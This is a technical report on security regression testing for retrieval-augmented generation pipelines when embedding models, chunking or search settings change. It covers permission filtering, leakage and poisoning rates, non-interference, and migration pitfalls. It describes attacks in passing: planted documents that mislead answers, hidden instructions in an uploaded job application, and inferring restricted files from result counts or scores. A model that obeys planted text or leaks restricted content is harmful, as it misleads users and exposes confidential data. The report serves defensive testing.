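# Security Regression Testing After Changes to Embedding Models, Chunking and Retrieval Settings in RAG Pipelines

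## How a RAG pipeline selects text, and what a security regression is

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a large language model, which writes the answer. A research team at Facebook (now Meta) introduced the technique in 2020, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Companies use RAG to let staff or customers ask questions about documents that were not in the language model's training data.

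People who run a RAG pipeline change it often. They replace the model that compares questions with passages, split the documents differently, or adjust how many passages the search returns. Each change alters which passages reach the language model. The aim is usually better answers, but the same change can let users see passages they aren't authorized to read, or rank a passage planted by an outsider higher in the results. Security regression testing means checking for both problems before the changed system goes live. In software engineering, a regression is something that used to work until a change broke it.

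### From document to answer

Suppose an engineer asks a company's internal assistant, "How much notice does our hosting supplier have to give before it raises prices?" The assistant searches the purchasing handbook, which answers the question and which all staff may read. It also searches the signed contract and a memo on the company's negotiating position, which only the legal department may read, and a folder where suppliers upload their own paperwork.

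Before anyone asks a question, a program prepares the documents, first by cutting each one into chunks that the system indexes and retrieves as units. Chunks are often a few hundred words long. Mu and colleagues note that large chunks can scatter the model's attention and obscure the main point, while small ones can break up the meaning of the text. If a cut falls between "the supplier must give ninety days' notice" and "except where energy costs rise", the search may find the notice period without its exception.

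An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers, in such a way that texts of similar meaning get vectors that lie close together. When the engineer's question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the system looks for the chunks whose vectors lie nearest. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a chunk vector c it is

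cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (|q| |c|)

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some systems use the plain dot product or the straight-line distance instead. The numbers mean something only within one embedding model. A similarity of 0.8 under one model and 0.8 under another are not the same degree of likeness, and two models can put the same chunks in quite different orders.

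The vectors are stored in an index, usually inside a vector database. Most of these databases can handle millions of vectors, according to Cisco's *Securing Vector Databases*. Comparing the question with every vector would find the exact nearest ones, but with a million vectors of a thousand numbers each, that takes a billion multiplications per question. Large systems therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only part of the collection. One common method links each vector to some of its near neighbours, forming a graph. The search starts somewhere in the graph, moves to linked vectors that are closer to the question, keeps a list of the closest found so far, and stops when no further step improves the list. A longer list makes the search more thorough but slower. The search can still miss some true nearest neighbours, so the result depends on the index settings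 as well as the embedding model.

The search returns the top-k, meaning the k highest-ranked chunks, and k is called the retrieval depth.

Vectors are good at paraphrase and weaker at exact terms such as a product code or a supplier's name. Many systems therefore run a keyword search alongside, usually with a scoring formula called BM25. Each word t of the question adds to a chunk's score the amount

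IDF(t) × f (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ (1 − b + b L / M))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, L is the chunk's length and M is the average chunk length. IDF(t) is larger when fewer chunks contain the word. The constant k₁, which is unrelated to the retrieval depth k, controls how quickly further repetitions of the word stop raising the score. The constant b controls how much a chunk's length lowers its score. Since f, L and M all depend on where the text is split, changing the chunking method changes keyword scores as well as vectors.

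Hybrid retrieval combines vector and keyword search, and Mu and colleagues call it the mainstream approach. *Vector search foundations* illustrates the benefit with a programmer who wants to know how to handle errors safely in Python. Vector search alone may return advice on keeping reptiles, because "safely", "handle" and "python" sit near animal-care text in many collections. Keyword search corrects the ranking by matching the exact programming terms. A common way to merge the two result lists is to add up 1/(60 + rank) for each list in which a chunk appears. A chunk ranked second by vector search and ninth by keyword search scores 1/62 + 1/69, or about 0.031. A chunk ranked first by vector search but missing from the keyword list scores only 1/61, or about 0.016.

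The last selection step is the reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved chunks. It typically reads the question and a chunk together, which is more accurate than comparing precomputed vectors but slower, so it runs only on the chunks already retrieved. The system then puts the top few chunks into a prompt with the question, and the language model writes the answer from them.

### Permission labels and where the filter sits

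Nothing in this machinery takes account of who is asking. Similarity is a relation between two texts, and the contract clause on price increases is very similar to the engineer's question. Suppose the search has a depth of six and no filter at all. Its result might look like this:

| Rank | Chunk | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract clause on price increases | Legal |
| 2 | Handbook paragraph on notice periods | All staff |
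| 3 | Memo on the negotiating position | Legal |
| 4 | Price notice from the supplier folder | All staff |
| 5 | Last year's contract | Legal |
| 6 | Handbook paragraph on renewals | All staff |

To keep the legal department's files from the engineer, the system needs to store a permission label with each chunk to record who may read it. The label normally comes from the source document, and every chunk cut from that document must carry it. The system also needs a filter that compares the labels with the user's rights. This filter can sit in three places.

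With pre-filtering, the system removes every chunk the engineer isn't allowed to read, and only then ranks the rest. The search fills all six places from the remaining chunks: the two handbook paragraphs, the supplier's notice and three lower-ranked chunks. *Securing RAG Pipelines* shows the usual form in code, where the program looks up the user's groups and clearance level and passes them to the database as a query filter.

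A filter can also run during the search. The database traverses its graph as usual, including forbidden vectors, but adds only chunks with matching labels to the results. This can look identical to pre-filtering in application code, because both send a condition with the query. The database product or its configuration determines which one runs. The difference matters when a user may read only a small part of the collection, because filtering during the search may return a short or poor list if the traversal ends before it reaches enough permitted chunks.

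Post-filtering removes forbidden results after the search has ranked everything. *Security for Legal SaaS* describes how the system traces each search result back to its source document and checks that document's access list before adding the result to the language model's context. In the table above, three of the six chunks pass this check. If all six had belonged to the legal department, the engineer would have received nothing, even if the right handbook paragraph had ranked seventh. Operators often compensate by fetching many more results than they need before filtering.

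Post-filtering has an advantage, however, because stored permission labels are copies that go out of date. *Securing RAG Pipelines* warns that vector databases synchronise permissions only periodically, and reports that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends verifying permissions at the data source where strong authorisation matters. A check against the source's access list catches a permission withdrawn an hour ago, which a filter on stored labels may miss. A pipeline can use both methods, filtering on labels to narrow the search and then checking the few remaining chunks at the source.

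The weakness of searching the entire index before checking permissions is that forbidden text takes part in the ranking. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) points out that many applications work this way, and that the number of results, the spread of scores and the response time can reveal something about documents the system never returns. An engineer who asks about a supplier and gets one result instead of the usual six could infer that restricted files on that supplier exist.

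Wherever the filter sits, it has to cover every read path, meaning every route by which stored text can reach the language model. These paths include vector search, keyword search in hybrid systems, caches, lookups by document number and features that fetch the neighbouring paragraph. A correct filter on the vector search does not protect the other paths.

### Two harms and three rates

A permission filter doesn't block the supplier's notice in fourth place, because the engineer is allowed to read it. By removing the legal files, the filter actually moves the notice up to second place. If the notice falsely states that suppliers may raise prices without warning, the assistant may repeat that to the engineer. This is corpus poisoning, which means planting documents in the store so that the search retrieves them and they influence the answer. *LLM08 Vector Embedding Weaknesses* describes a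 similar case at a fictional finance company that lets outside partners upload product documentation, where an attacker disguises a false price list as a routine update.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the wrongful release of protected text as a breach of confidentiality and planted text as a breach of integrity. A third class, availability, covers attacks that make a system refuse legitimate questions, which planted text can also do. Of the 64 papers in the survey that mainly present attacks, 42 are about planting content before retrieval and 16 are about inferring or extracting private content. Only 15 of the 135 works surveyed are mainly about evaluation. A team looking for published methods will therefore find far more on poisoning than on permissions, though these counts reflect what researchers chose to study and are weak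 evidence of which harm is more common in practice.

Three rates measure the harms, each as a share of a set of test queries. For permissions, each test query must pair a question with the user who asks it, because some users may be allowed to see a chunk that others are not.

The leakage rate is the share of test queries that return at least one chunk the user may not read. Under post-filtering, the test should count leaks after the filter runs, so that forbidden chunks the filter removes are not counted. The rate is stricter than the definition of disclosure in Xu and colleagues' survey, which allows protected text to support an answer as long as the system does not reveal more than policy permits. Here a forbidden chunk counts even if the final answer never mentions it, because once the chunk is in the prompt, the only remaining safeguard is that the language model might leave it out of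 the answer. The rate does not account for severity, so a leaked salary file counts the same as a leaked seating plan. It also misses information that users could infer from result counts or timing.

Poisoning has two rates because a planted document must meet two conditions, which Mu and colleagues call the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The text must resemble the target question closely enough to enter the top-k, and it must then mislead the model into giving the attacker's answer. Exposure is the share of test queries for which a poisoned chunk enters the top-k, and the attack success rate is the share for which the final answer is the one the attacker wanted. If a poisoned chunk enters the top-k for 60 of 200 test questions, and 45 answers come out as the attacker intended, exposure is 30 percent and the attack success rate is 22.5 percent. In the other 15 of those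 60 cases, the reranker may have dropped the planted chunk, or the language model may have read it and still answered correctly.

Embedding models, chunking and search settings most directly affect exposure. If the language model resists the planted text, the attack success rate can stay low even as exposure rises. That protection may disappear when someone replaces the language model.

### What counts as a security regression

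In this report, the baseline is the configuration now in use and the candidate is the changed one. A security regression is a security property that held for the baseline and fails, or is measurably weaker, for the candidate. A permission property normally either holds or fails. For example, the property that no test user receives a forbidden chunk fails if even one does. Resistance to poisoning is a matter of degree, because few systems can achieve zero exposure. Testers therefore compare the exposure rates of the baseline and the candidate, and a regression requires an increase larger than chance would produce.

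Because the definition compares behaviour, a change can cause a security regression by exposing an old fault. Suppose the contract clause never had a permission label. Under the old embedding model it ranked fourteenth for every question anyone tested, so with a depth of six nobody received it. Under the new model it ranks first, so the candidate leaks the clause where the baseline did not, even though the change did not touch permissions. A change can also create the fault itself, for instance when a new chunking program fails to copy the labels.

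Ordinary quality tests are poorly suited to catching either case. Such a test uses a list of questions, each with its relevant chunks marked, and measures what share of those chunks the search finds. Suppose three chunks are marked relevant to the engineer's question: the handbook paragraph, the contract clause and the memo. The baseline finds only the handbook paragraph and scores one third. The candidate also finds the clause and scores two thirds. The score doubles only because the candidate returned a clause the engineer isn't allowed to read. The test doesn't record who is asking, so it can't detect the leak. It often runs under a service account that is allowed to read everything, in which case no chunk is forbidden and the leakage rate is always zero.

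Checks on the finished answer can also miss poisoning. A common check tests whether the retrieved chunks support the answer, and an answer copied from a planted chunk passes because the chunk does support it. Quality tests also usually run on a clean collection, which has no planted text to find. Researchers treat quality and security tests separately too. Xu and colleagues, for example, left the benchmark RAGBench out of their survey because it evaluates ordinary RAG quality.

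The production log may not help either. In *LLM08 Vector Embedding Weaknesses*, an attacker obtains a document meant for others and remarks that the logs show a normal query and that "There is no anomaly to detect." An employee asked a question and the system returned similar text, as it does in normal operation.

### The OWASP entries

The best-known public guidance on these weaknesses comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that maintains a ranked list of ten risks for applications built on language models. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* records that the category for vectors and embeddings joined the list in eighth place in the 2025 edition.

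OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* covers both harms. It describes a shared database in which one group's query retrieves another group's text, and a screening system that obeys instructions hidden in a job application. It recommends permission-aware stores and strict partitioning between groups of users to prevent such leaks. To guard against hidden instructions, it recommends using trusted sources and regularly auditing the knowledge base for hidden code and poisoning. It also recommends tamper-proof logs of retrieval.

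The 2025 entry does not recommend repeating security tests after a change of embedding model, chunking or search settings. Its closest advice is to monitor how retrieval affects the language model's behaviour, and its example is a loss of empathy in answers about student debt. The audits are no substitute for repeating the tests, because they inspect documents. Changing the embedding model leaves every document unchanged, so an audit would still pass.

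OWASP (2026) released the current edition on August 3, 2026, and the category is now LLM09. The move means little in itself because the ranking method also changed. Earlier editions ranked risks by community vote alone. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), this edition gives the vote three quarters of the weight and 6,639 classified incidents the remaining quarter, and the category's scope is unchanged. Other accounts emphasize the retrieval layer. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) treats the embedding layer as part of the trust boundary wherever similarity search selects what the model reads, and stresses that many attacks succeed with no instructions in the retrieved text. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* adds that customers of a shared system may be able to infer things about each other's documents even with authentication in place.

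OWASP's own summary of the 2026 edition does not mention retesting after a change. Neither does its September announcement, which lists updated rankings, wider threat coverage and new mappings to other frameworks (OWASP, 2026). HackerDNA, Respan, Invicti and SC Media do not report any such recommendation in LLM09 either. HackerDNA advises testers to query for content they should not see and to measure result counts, scores and delays, but only as part of a one-off assessment. Respan sells a testing service whose grade can block a release, but this service is not part of the OWASP list. Because summaries leave things out, these sources are only weak evidence that the full 2026 entry lacks a retesting recommendation. The 2025 text does not require teams to retest after re-embedding their documents, and there is no good reason yet to assume that the 2026 edition does.

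## Why a permission filter should survive a change of embedding model

A search can apply two separate tests to a chunk: whether it is relevant to the question, and whether the user may read it. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, define the results of a secure search as the documents that pass both:

{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

Here D is the collection, q is the question, u is the user and θ is a cut-off for relevance. P is the access policy, which permits or denies access for each pair of user and document. The embedding model affects only relevance, which depends on the question and the document.

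Perm(u) is the set of chunks that user u may read. A secure search returns only chunks in Perm(u), whatever relevance function it uses. With a new embedding model, the search may return different or even useless chunks from that set, but it can't return any from outside it. The same is true of a lower cut-off, a larger k or a new reranker. If a new model moves the supplier contract from fourteenth place to first, the engineer still doesn't receive it, because the legal department's label excludes the engineer regardless of where the contract ranks.

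Changing the chunking is a partial exception because it replaces the members of D, though not the policy. The argument applies to a new chunk only if that chunk has the correct label.

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the two tests separate. A fixed program, called the gate, decides whether a person may receive a document. Its inputs are the person's role, the context of that role, the people assigned to them, and the document's access list, sensitivity tier and subject. The gate never reads the document's text, its embedding or the wording of the request. The researchers paired 24 fictional patients and staff with 105 synthetic documents, and the gate's decisions matched the written policy for all 2,520 pairs. This is a check on the code, since a program that applies a rule to its own inputs should get every case right. The researchers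 could run this check without any searches, which would be impossible if access depended on similarity.

### What the argument assumes

The labels have to be correct. Arceo and Narsing assume that the system records each document's owner when the document enters the store, and that the record never changes. That assumption suits a service that keeps several customers' documents apart, but it is less realistic inside a company, where people change departments and documents get new owners.

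The login system must also identify the user correctly, because a filter given another employee's groups will return that employee's documents. The database must then apply the filter. If it ignores the filter, the application can get unfiltered results even after sending the right condition.

Finally, every read path needs the permission check. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) proves a related result for assistants that remember conversations with different groups of people. If the identities, labels and checking code are correct, and every route from memory to the language model runs the check, then nothing forbidden enters the model's context. This holds even if the ranking is poor or manipulated, although a poor ranking can still make answers less useful by pushing the best permitted text out of the top-k.

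Arceo and Narsing treat the language model as untrusted too, since it may repeat anything in its prompt, so the filter must run before the system builds the prompt. Their guarantee does not cover a compromised server, information that leaks through timing, or facts the language model learned in training.

None of these assumptions concerns the embedding model, but installing a new model can still break them, for instance if the program that rebuilds the index fails to copy the labels.

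### Why post-filtering ties security to ranking

Post-filtering also satisfies the formula, because every result that passes the filter is in Perm(u). Its weakness is that the ranking determines how many permitted results remain and how much forbidden text the application must handle to get them.

Suppose a user may read 1 percent of a large collection, and those chunks are scattered at random through the ranking. Each result then has a 99 percent chance of being forbidden. With k = 10, the chance that all ten are forbidden is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, so nine questions in ten return nothing. Raising k helps, at a price:

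| k | Permitted chunks, on average | Forbidden chunks, on average | Chance of no permitted chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 90% |
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 37% |
| 500 | 5 | 495 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 990 | less than 0.01% |

With pre-filtering, k = 10 would return ten permitted chunks and no forbidden ones, provided the user may read at least ten.

Real rankings aren't random, because people often ask about their own work, and the chunks they are permitted to read probably rank higher than they would by chance. Someone asking about another department's business may do worse than the table suggests. The embedding model affects the rankings in both cases, so a value of k that worked for the baseline may return too few permitted chunks with the candidate. Arceo and Narsing fetched five times as many results as they needed and then filtered them. The share of relevant permitted chunks they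 found fell from 100 percent in a collection of 100 chunks to 0.2 percent in one of 50,000. The filter still blocked all the forbidden text, but the search became less useful.

At k = 500, about 495 forbidden chunks enter the application with every question. Any reranker, cache or debugging log between the search and the filter receives all of them. If another company runs the reranker, restricted text leaves the organization before the filter can remove it.

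Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, consider post-filtering alone insufficient for regulated data. In their example of an insurer's assistant, they filter on stored labels first, then check the results again. They put the most restricted documents in a separate collection that ordinary searches can't reach. Separate collections give the strongest isolation, but each one adds storage and administration. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on RAG defences, likewise concludes that late permission checks are much riskier than early ones.

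Pre-filtering can also fail, because the database will return forbidden chunks if a programmer leaves the permission condition out of a query. But post-filtering brings forbidden text into the application even when it works correctly, so more components have to handle that text safely.

### Non-interference

So far the aim has been to keep forbidden text away from the user. A stronger property, called non-interference, requires that changing text a user may not read changes nothing that user can observe. *Blockaid* (2022), which describes a system for enforcing data access policies in web applications, uses a definition of this kind. For a RAG search it becomes:

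if Perm(u, D) = Perm(u, D′), then Output(u, q, D) = Output(u, q, D′)

D and D′ are two versions of the collection that differ only in text hidden from the user. If the user can tell them apart by asking questions, the system fails the test.

In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) write post-filtering as P(Q(D)), where the database runs the query Q on all the data D and then applies the policy P to the result. In the opposite order, Q(P(D)), the query runs only on permitted data, so hidden text can't influence the result.

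The engineer's search from the previous section, where three of the six results passed the filter, shows how P(Q(D)) can fail. Suppose the legal department deletes its memo on the negotiating position. The chunk that ranked seventh then enters the top six. If all staff may read that chunk, the engineer now receives four results instead of three. Neither search returned forbidden text, but deleting a file the engineer isn't supposed to know about changed the results.

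Keyword search can cause the same problem in another way. BM25 scores use collection-wide statistics, such as average chunk length, that usually include hidden chunks. Espiritu and Cash show that the scores of visible documents can therefore reveal information about hidden ones.

Liu separates three levels of protection. Context exclusion means forbidden text never reaches the language model. Slot noninterference means forbidden items also never take up places in the results, so they can't push permitted items out. Selection noninterference means the statistics used for ranking also leave out forbidden text. Liu's two reference systems achieve context exclusion and slot noninterference. Liu doesn't claim selection noninterference, which would need separate index statistics for each audience.

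Pre-filtering alone therefore doesn't guarantee full non-interference if the keyword scores still use shared statistics. Exact vector search avoids this problem because the cosine similarity between a question and a chunk depends only on those two vectors. Approximate vector search can reintroduce it, since hidden chunks may shape the graph that the search follows.

Under the assumptions above, changing the embedding model can't break context exclusion, but it can change how much a post-filtered system reveals indirectly. If the new model ranks restricted files higher, users may see shorter result lists for queries on the subjects those files cover, even though the leakage rate stays at zero.

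The wording of a reply also matters. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), which concerns AI agents with long-term memory, warns that telling a user about records they are not authorized to view reveals that the records exist. It proposes that a reply about withheld records should look the same as a reply about records that don't exist, where the policy requires secrecy. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), which concerns assistants that query company databases, lists one option as returning the permitted part of an answer with an explicit explanation. Such an explanation helps an employee find out whom to ask for access and does little harm when the existence of a contract is common knowledge, but it would be a poor choice for a disciplinary file.

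### What users can infer from permitted text

A document filter checks each chunk separately, but the language model reads the retrieved chunks together. Suppose all staff may read a budget page that puts yearly hosting costs at $480,000 and an equipment list that shows 400 rented servers. Dividing the cost by the number of servers gives $1,200 per server, which is the confidential rate in the legal department's contract. The assistant can therefore tell an engineer the rate without retrieving the contract.

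*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that if access control only decides what enters a model's context, the model may still reveal unauthorized information by combining details in that context, making inferences from it, or drawing on its training.

The filter worked correctly, since the engineer was entitled to read both pages and could have done the division by hand. The system also satisfies non-interference, because its answer would be the same if the contract said something else. The mistake arguably lies in the policy, which allowed access to two figures that together reveal a third. But RAG makes that inference easier. The engineer might never have opened both pages, whereas the assistant can combine them in response to a casual question. Whether it does so depends on the ranking, and a new embedding model may bring the two pages into the same top-k for the first time,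 so the independence argument doesn't extend to inference.

*Beyond Document Retrieval* recommends finer permissions, with separate checks on the person or thing a question is about, the business area, and the individual fields in a record, all made outside the language model. A company could then hide the server count while leaving the rest of the equipment list visible. This works best for databases, where the fields already exist. The labels in Privacy Conductor cover whole documents, so a medical record with a diagnosis and a billing code gets one decision for both.

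Liu proposes a rule for stored summaries and other derived text. If the system can't keep the material from different sources separate, only people who may read all the sources may read the result. A summary of a legal memo and a finance report would be open only to people with access to both. The rule wouldn't hide the hosting rate, though, because all staff may read both of the pages it is derived from.

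Sun and colleagues try to control the language model directly by training small add-on modules that adjust its internal activity according to the user's permission level. In their tests on medical-system data, between 0 and 2.5 percent of answers disclosed restricted information. The tests mainly measured whether the model revealed fields above the user's level, which is easier to check than whether it drew a forbidden conclusion from permitted facts. The modules also work with only one language model, so a team that replaces the model would have to retrain and retest them.

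No document filter completely solves the inference problem, because the number of combinations of documents grows much faster than the number of documents. Companies can protect the few conclusions they care most about by restricting access to one of the facts needed to reach each one.

### Fixed rules and learned filters

The independence argument applies to fixed rules, such as "only members of the legal group may read this chunk". Some systems instead use a model to judge whether a question or answer suits the user's role. The access decision then depends on that model, and replacing it may change who can see what.

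*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) compared a permission filter based on language models with a fixed filter that matched the user's character class against tags on each document. The documents were 603 spell descriptions from the game Dungeons & Dragons, each tagged with the classes allowed to use the spell. The researchers wrote 389 questions, 261 of which the system should block. The filter based on language models made the right decision for 85 percent of the questions with the best of four models and 75 percent with the worst. The fixed filter scored between 90 and 92 percent with the same four models writing the answers. The researchers attribute its errors to searches that missed the right spell and to answers that the language model produced from its own knowledge. Neither is a wrong permission decision, so the scores understate the rule's reliability. Public game rules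 are also an unusually hard test for secrecy, because the models had probably seen them in training.

ARBITER also discards chunks whose similarity to the question is below 0.5, a cut-off found by experiment and meant partly to reduce leaks. Similarity scores from different embedding models aren't comparable, so the same cut-off could admit far more text after a model change. Any team that uses a similarity threshold as a security control would have to set it again.

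The wording of a question can also affect learned filters. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites a company confidentiality filter that, when users left out the project's name, caught only about 74 percent of the cases it should have. A rule that checks only the user's identity and the document's label can't fail this way.

A fixed rule can still give the wrong people access if a model wrote the labels it relies on. Thornton and colleagues tested six language models in seven configurations. The models chose the right sensitivity tier for 78 to 86 percent of documents, but some did far worse on access lists, and the weakest reproduced the correct list for only 23 percent of documents. When the researchers repeated an identical labelling request five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed, depending on the configuration. A team that uses a model to relabel its documents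 during a migration may therefore change people's access without editing any rules.

Other researchers have built fixed rules into the vectors themselves. Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, analyse several such designs. One adds extra coordinates to each vector, which they call an anchor. Chunks under the same policy share an anchor, and the anchors of different policies are at right angles. The system adds the anchor for the user's policy to the question as well. If s is the original cosine similarity and M is the length of the anchor, the new similarity is

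same policy: (s + M²) / (1 + M²)

different policy: s / (1 + M²)

Because s lies between −1 and 1, every permitted chunk outranks every forbidden one when M² is greater than 2. With M = 2, permitted chunks score at least 0.6 and forbidden ones at most 0.2. This holds for any embedding model whose vectors have length 1. Nouyep and colleagues tested published designs of this general kind with three embedding models, on 3,600 documents under nine policies, and found no forbidden chunks in the results.

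However, the guarantee covers only the order of the results. If a user may read eight chunks and k is ten, the last two places go to forbidden chunks unless another check removes them. The protection also depends on keeping the transformation secret. Nouyep and colleagues found that someone with enough matching pairs of original and transformed vectors could imitate another policy's queries. For some designs, the number of pairs needed rose from 500 to 1,800 as the embedding vectors got longer. Switching to a model with shorter vectors could therefore weaken this protection even though the search results still look correctly separated.

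## How re-embedding, re-chunking and new settings undo access control

A permission filter can work independently of the embedding model, but it needs a correct label on every chunk, a database that can filter on that label, and a check on every read path. Changing the model, the chunking or the search settings can break any of these, usually as a side effect of work unrelated to permissions.

The evidence is uneven. Researchers have measured how similarity scores shift between models, and vendors document several ways for an index to lose its labels. One engineer has used synthetic data to demonstrate failures in caches and in lookups by document number. Most of the chunking failures are inferred from how the techniques work.

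### Why a new model means a new index

Vectors are comparable only within one embedding model, so a team can't replace the model and keep the old vectors. According to Google's *Embeddings*, vectors from gemini-embedding-001 and gemini-embedding-2 are incompatible, and customers who upgrade must re-embed all their data. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) makes the same point about different versions of a single model.

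Teams often don't choose when to migrate, because providers retire old models. Requests to three older Cohere models have failed since April 4, 2026, according to Cohere's *Retirement of Embed v2.0 and Aya Expanse / Vision 8B* (2026). Microsoft and Google Cloud have set April 2027 retirement dates for several models they host, and Google's *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API* gave an earlier date for one of them on a different Google service.

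| Service | Models | Retirement date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | text-embedding-004 | January 14, 2026 |
| Cohere | embed-english-v2.0, embed-english-light-v2.0, embed-multilingual-v2.0 | April 4, 2026 |
| Google Cloud | text-embedding-004, text-embedding-005, text-multilingual-embedding-002 | April 1, 2027 |
| Microsoft Azure | text-embedding-3-large, text-embedding-3-small, text-embedding-ada-002 | April 15, 2027 |

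The three models on Azure come from OpenAI. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI listed no embedding model for shutdown on its own service. It promises at least six months' notice there before shutting down generally available models. Earlier that year, it had emailed customers that text-embedding-3-small would be discontinued, then wrote again to say the email was a mistake. In *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers worried about having to re-embed their entire history.

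Six months is plenty of time to recompute the embeddings. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* gives a time of a little over ten hours to re-embed 138 million documents on eight high-end GPUs. It is harder to carry over everything the index stores alongside the vectors.

In *When the Bill Falls*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the standard procedure as building a second index beside the old one, validating it, switching traffic over and retiring the old index. Until the old index is retired, every write has to go to both, including deletions and permission changes. Suppose a program re-embeds the collection from Monday's export. On Wednesday the legal department deletes a memo on its negotiating position and removes a departing colleague from a contract's list of readers. If those changes reach only the old index, the memo and the colleague's access both come back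 when the new index goes live on Friday.

We can see without an experiment that a missed write has this effect, but how often teams miss one is unknown. Eric (2026), in *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題*, part of a Chinese-language tutorial series on AI security, reports the opposite case. In an experiment from the same series, a language model kept reading a withdrawn document until someone rebuilt the derived collection. Rebuilding from the live source removes deleted text, but rebuilding from an old export can restore it.

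An adapter can postpone re-embedding. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) describes a small trained transformation that maps each new question vector into the old model's space, so the old index can stay in service with its labels unchanged. Vejendla reports that this recovers 95 to 99 percent of the recall of a full re-embedding, where recall is the share of relevant documents that the search finds. Zhao and colleagues object that an adapter is useful only if it beats the old model. In one of their upgrades, this required 94.7 percent of the new model's recall, but the best of five kinds of adapter reached 64 percent. An adapter may therefore be safe for permissions but give worse search results than keeping the old model.

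The other shortcut finds candidates in the old index, then re-embeds and re-ranks them with the new model at query time. The system also searches a small new index of documents that have already moved or that arrived after the migration began. Because each question runs against both indexes, both need the same labels and filter. This state can last a long time. In the same upgrade, the method had re-embedded only 26.4 percent of the collection by the end of the test queries. Zhao and colleagues point out that neither shortcut avoids any re-embedding if the team wants to retire the old index.

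### Labels that go missing, go stale or can't be used

Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search service, can copy a file's permissions from its source into the index. Certain indexing features don't support this for files in one of Microsoft's storage services, and Microsoft warns that content indexed with them has no document-level permissions. If a team rebuilds its index with one of these features and the old index didn't use it, the permissions disappear even though nobody edited them.

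What happens next depends on how the team wrote its filter. Take two versions of the rule that keeps engineers out of legal files:

- show a chunk if its list of readers includes "engineering"
- show a chunk unless its label is "legal only"

The rule that requires a matching label hides a chunk with no label, while the rule that shows everything not explicitly denied exposes it. Both rules give the same results while every chunk has a label, so tests on the old index won't reveal which one the team has. Microsoft says its indexer doesn't process documents with sensitivity labels, such as "confidential", when a team uses an unsupported indexing feature. This removes some search results but avoids exposing confidential files by accident.

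Labels copied to the new index can also be wrong. In a pipeline that Microsoft engineers built for SharePoint, the company's document-sharing product, every step after the initial import uses a stored copy of the permissions. For sensitivity labels, Microsoft notes that a change at the source doesn't reach the index until the next successful indexing run. Copying labels from the old index to the new one carries over that delay. If the scheduled job that refreshes permissions still updates the old index, the labels in the new one will never change, and more of them will become wrong as employees transfer or leave.

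A permission label can even be present and correct but unusable for filtering. When a team creates an index in Amazon S3 Vectors, it can declare some stored fields non-filterable. AWS's *Creating a vector index in a vector bucket* explains that fields are filterable by default and that the team can't change this setting after creating the index. According to other AWS documentation, non-filterable fields are meant for data such as the chunk's original text, which would otherwise count against the size limit on filterable data. If a migration script declares the permission field non-filterable too, anyone who inspects a chunk will see the right label, but the search can't filter on it. Microsoft says Azure AI Search similarly requires permission data to be in filterable text fields.

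The proper repair is to recreate the index. A team facing a retirement deadline may prefer to drop the condition from the query and check labels afterwards in the application, which introduces all the weaknesses of post-filtering. The vendors document the settings, but this account of how a team would respond is a plausible guess.

A new model can also come with a new interface. Given a list of texts, gemini-embedding-001 returns one vector for each. According to Google's documentation, gemini-embedding-2 returns a single combined vector when a program passes several inputs directly in one request. To get separate vectors, the program must wrap each input or use a batch service. A migration script that doesn't check that it received one vector per chunk might store the combined vector with every chunk in the batch. Labels would still keep the legal department's chunks away from the engineer,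 but restricted text would now influence where the permitted chunks rank. The rankings would also be so poor that someone would probably notice.

### Cut-offs tuned for the old model

Many systems compare similarity scores with a fixed cut-off. The order in which two models rank texts is often similar, but the scores themselves can differ enormously. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, ran six embedding models on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. People gave 24.5 percent of the pairs a rating of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models accepted very different shares at the same value:

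| Embedding model | Pairs scoring at least 0.8 | Share of those that people also rated at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 26.1% | 67.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 26.9% | 63.9% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% |

A team that moved from all-mpnet to gte-base and kept its cut-off of 0.8 would accept nearly five times as many pairs, most of them not very similar. The exact shares depend on the benchmark, which contains many more similar pairs than a random sample of questions. But the gap is too large for the choice of data to explain. With gte-base and e5-base, pairs that score about 0.8 have an average human rating of about 0.2.

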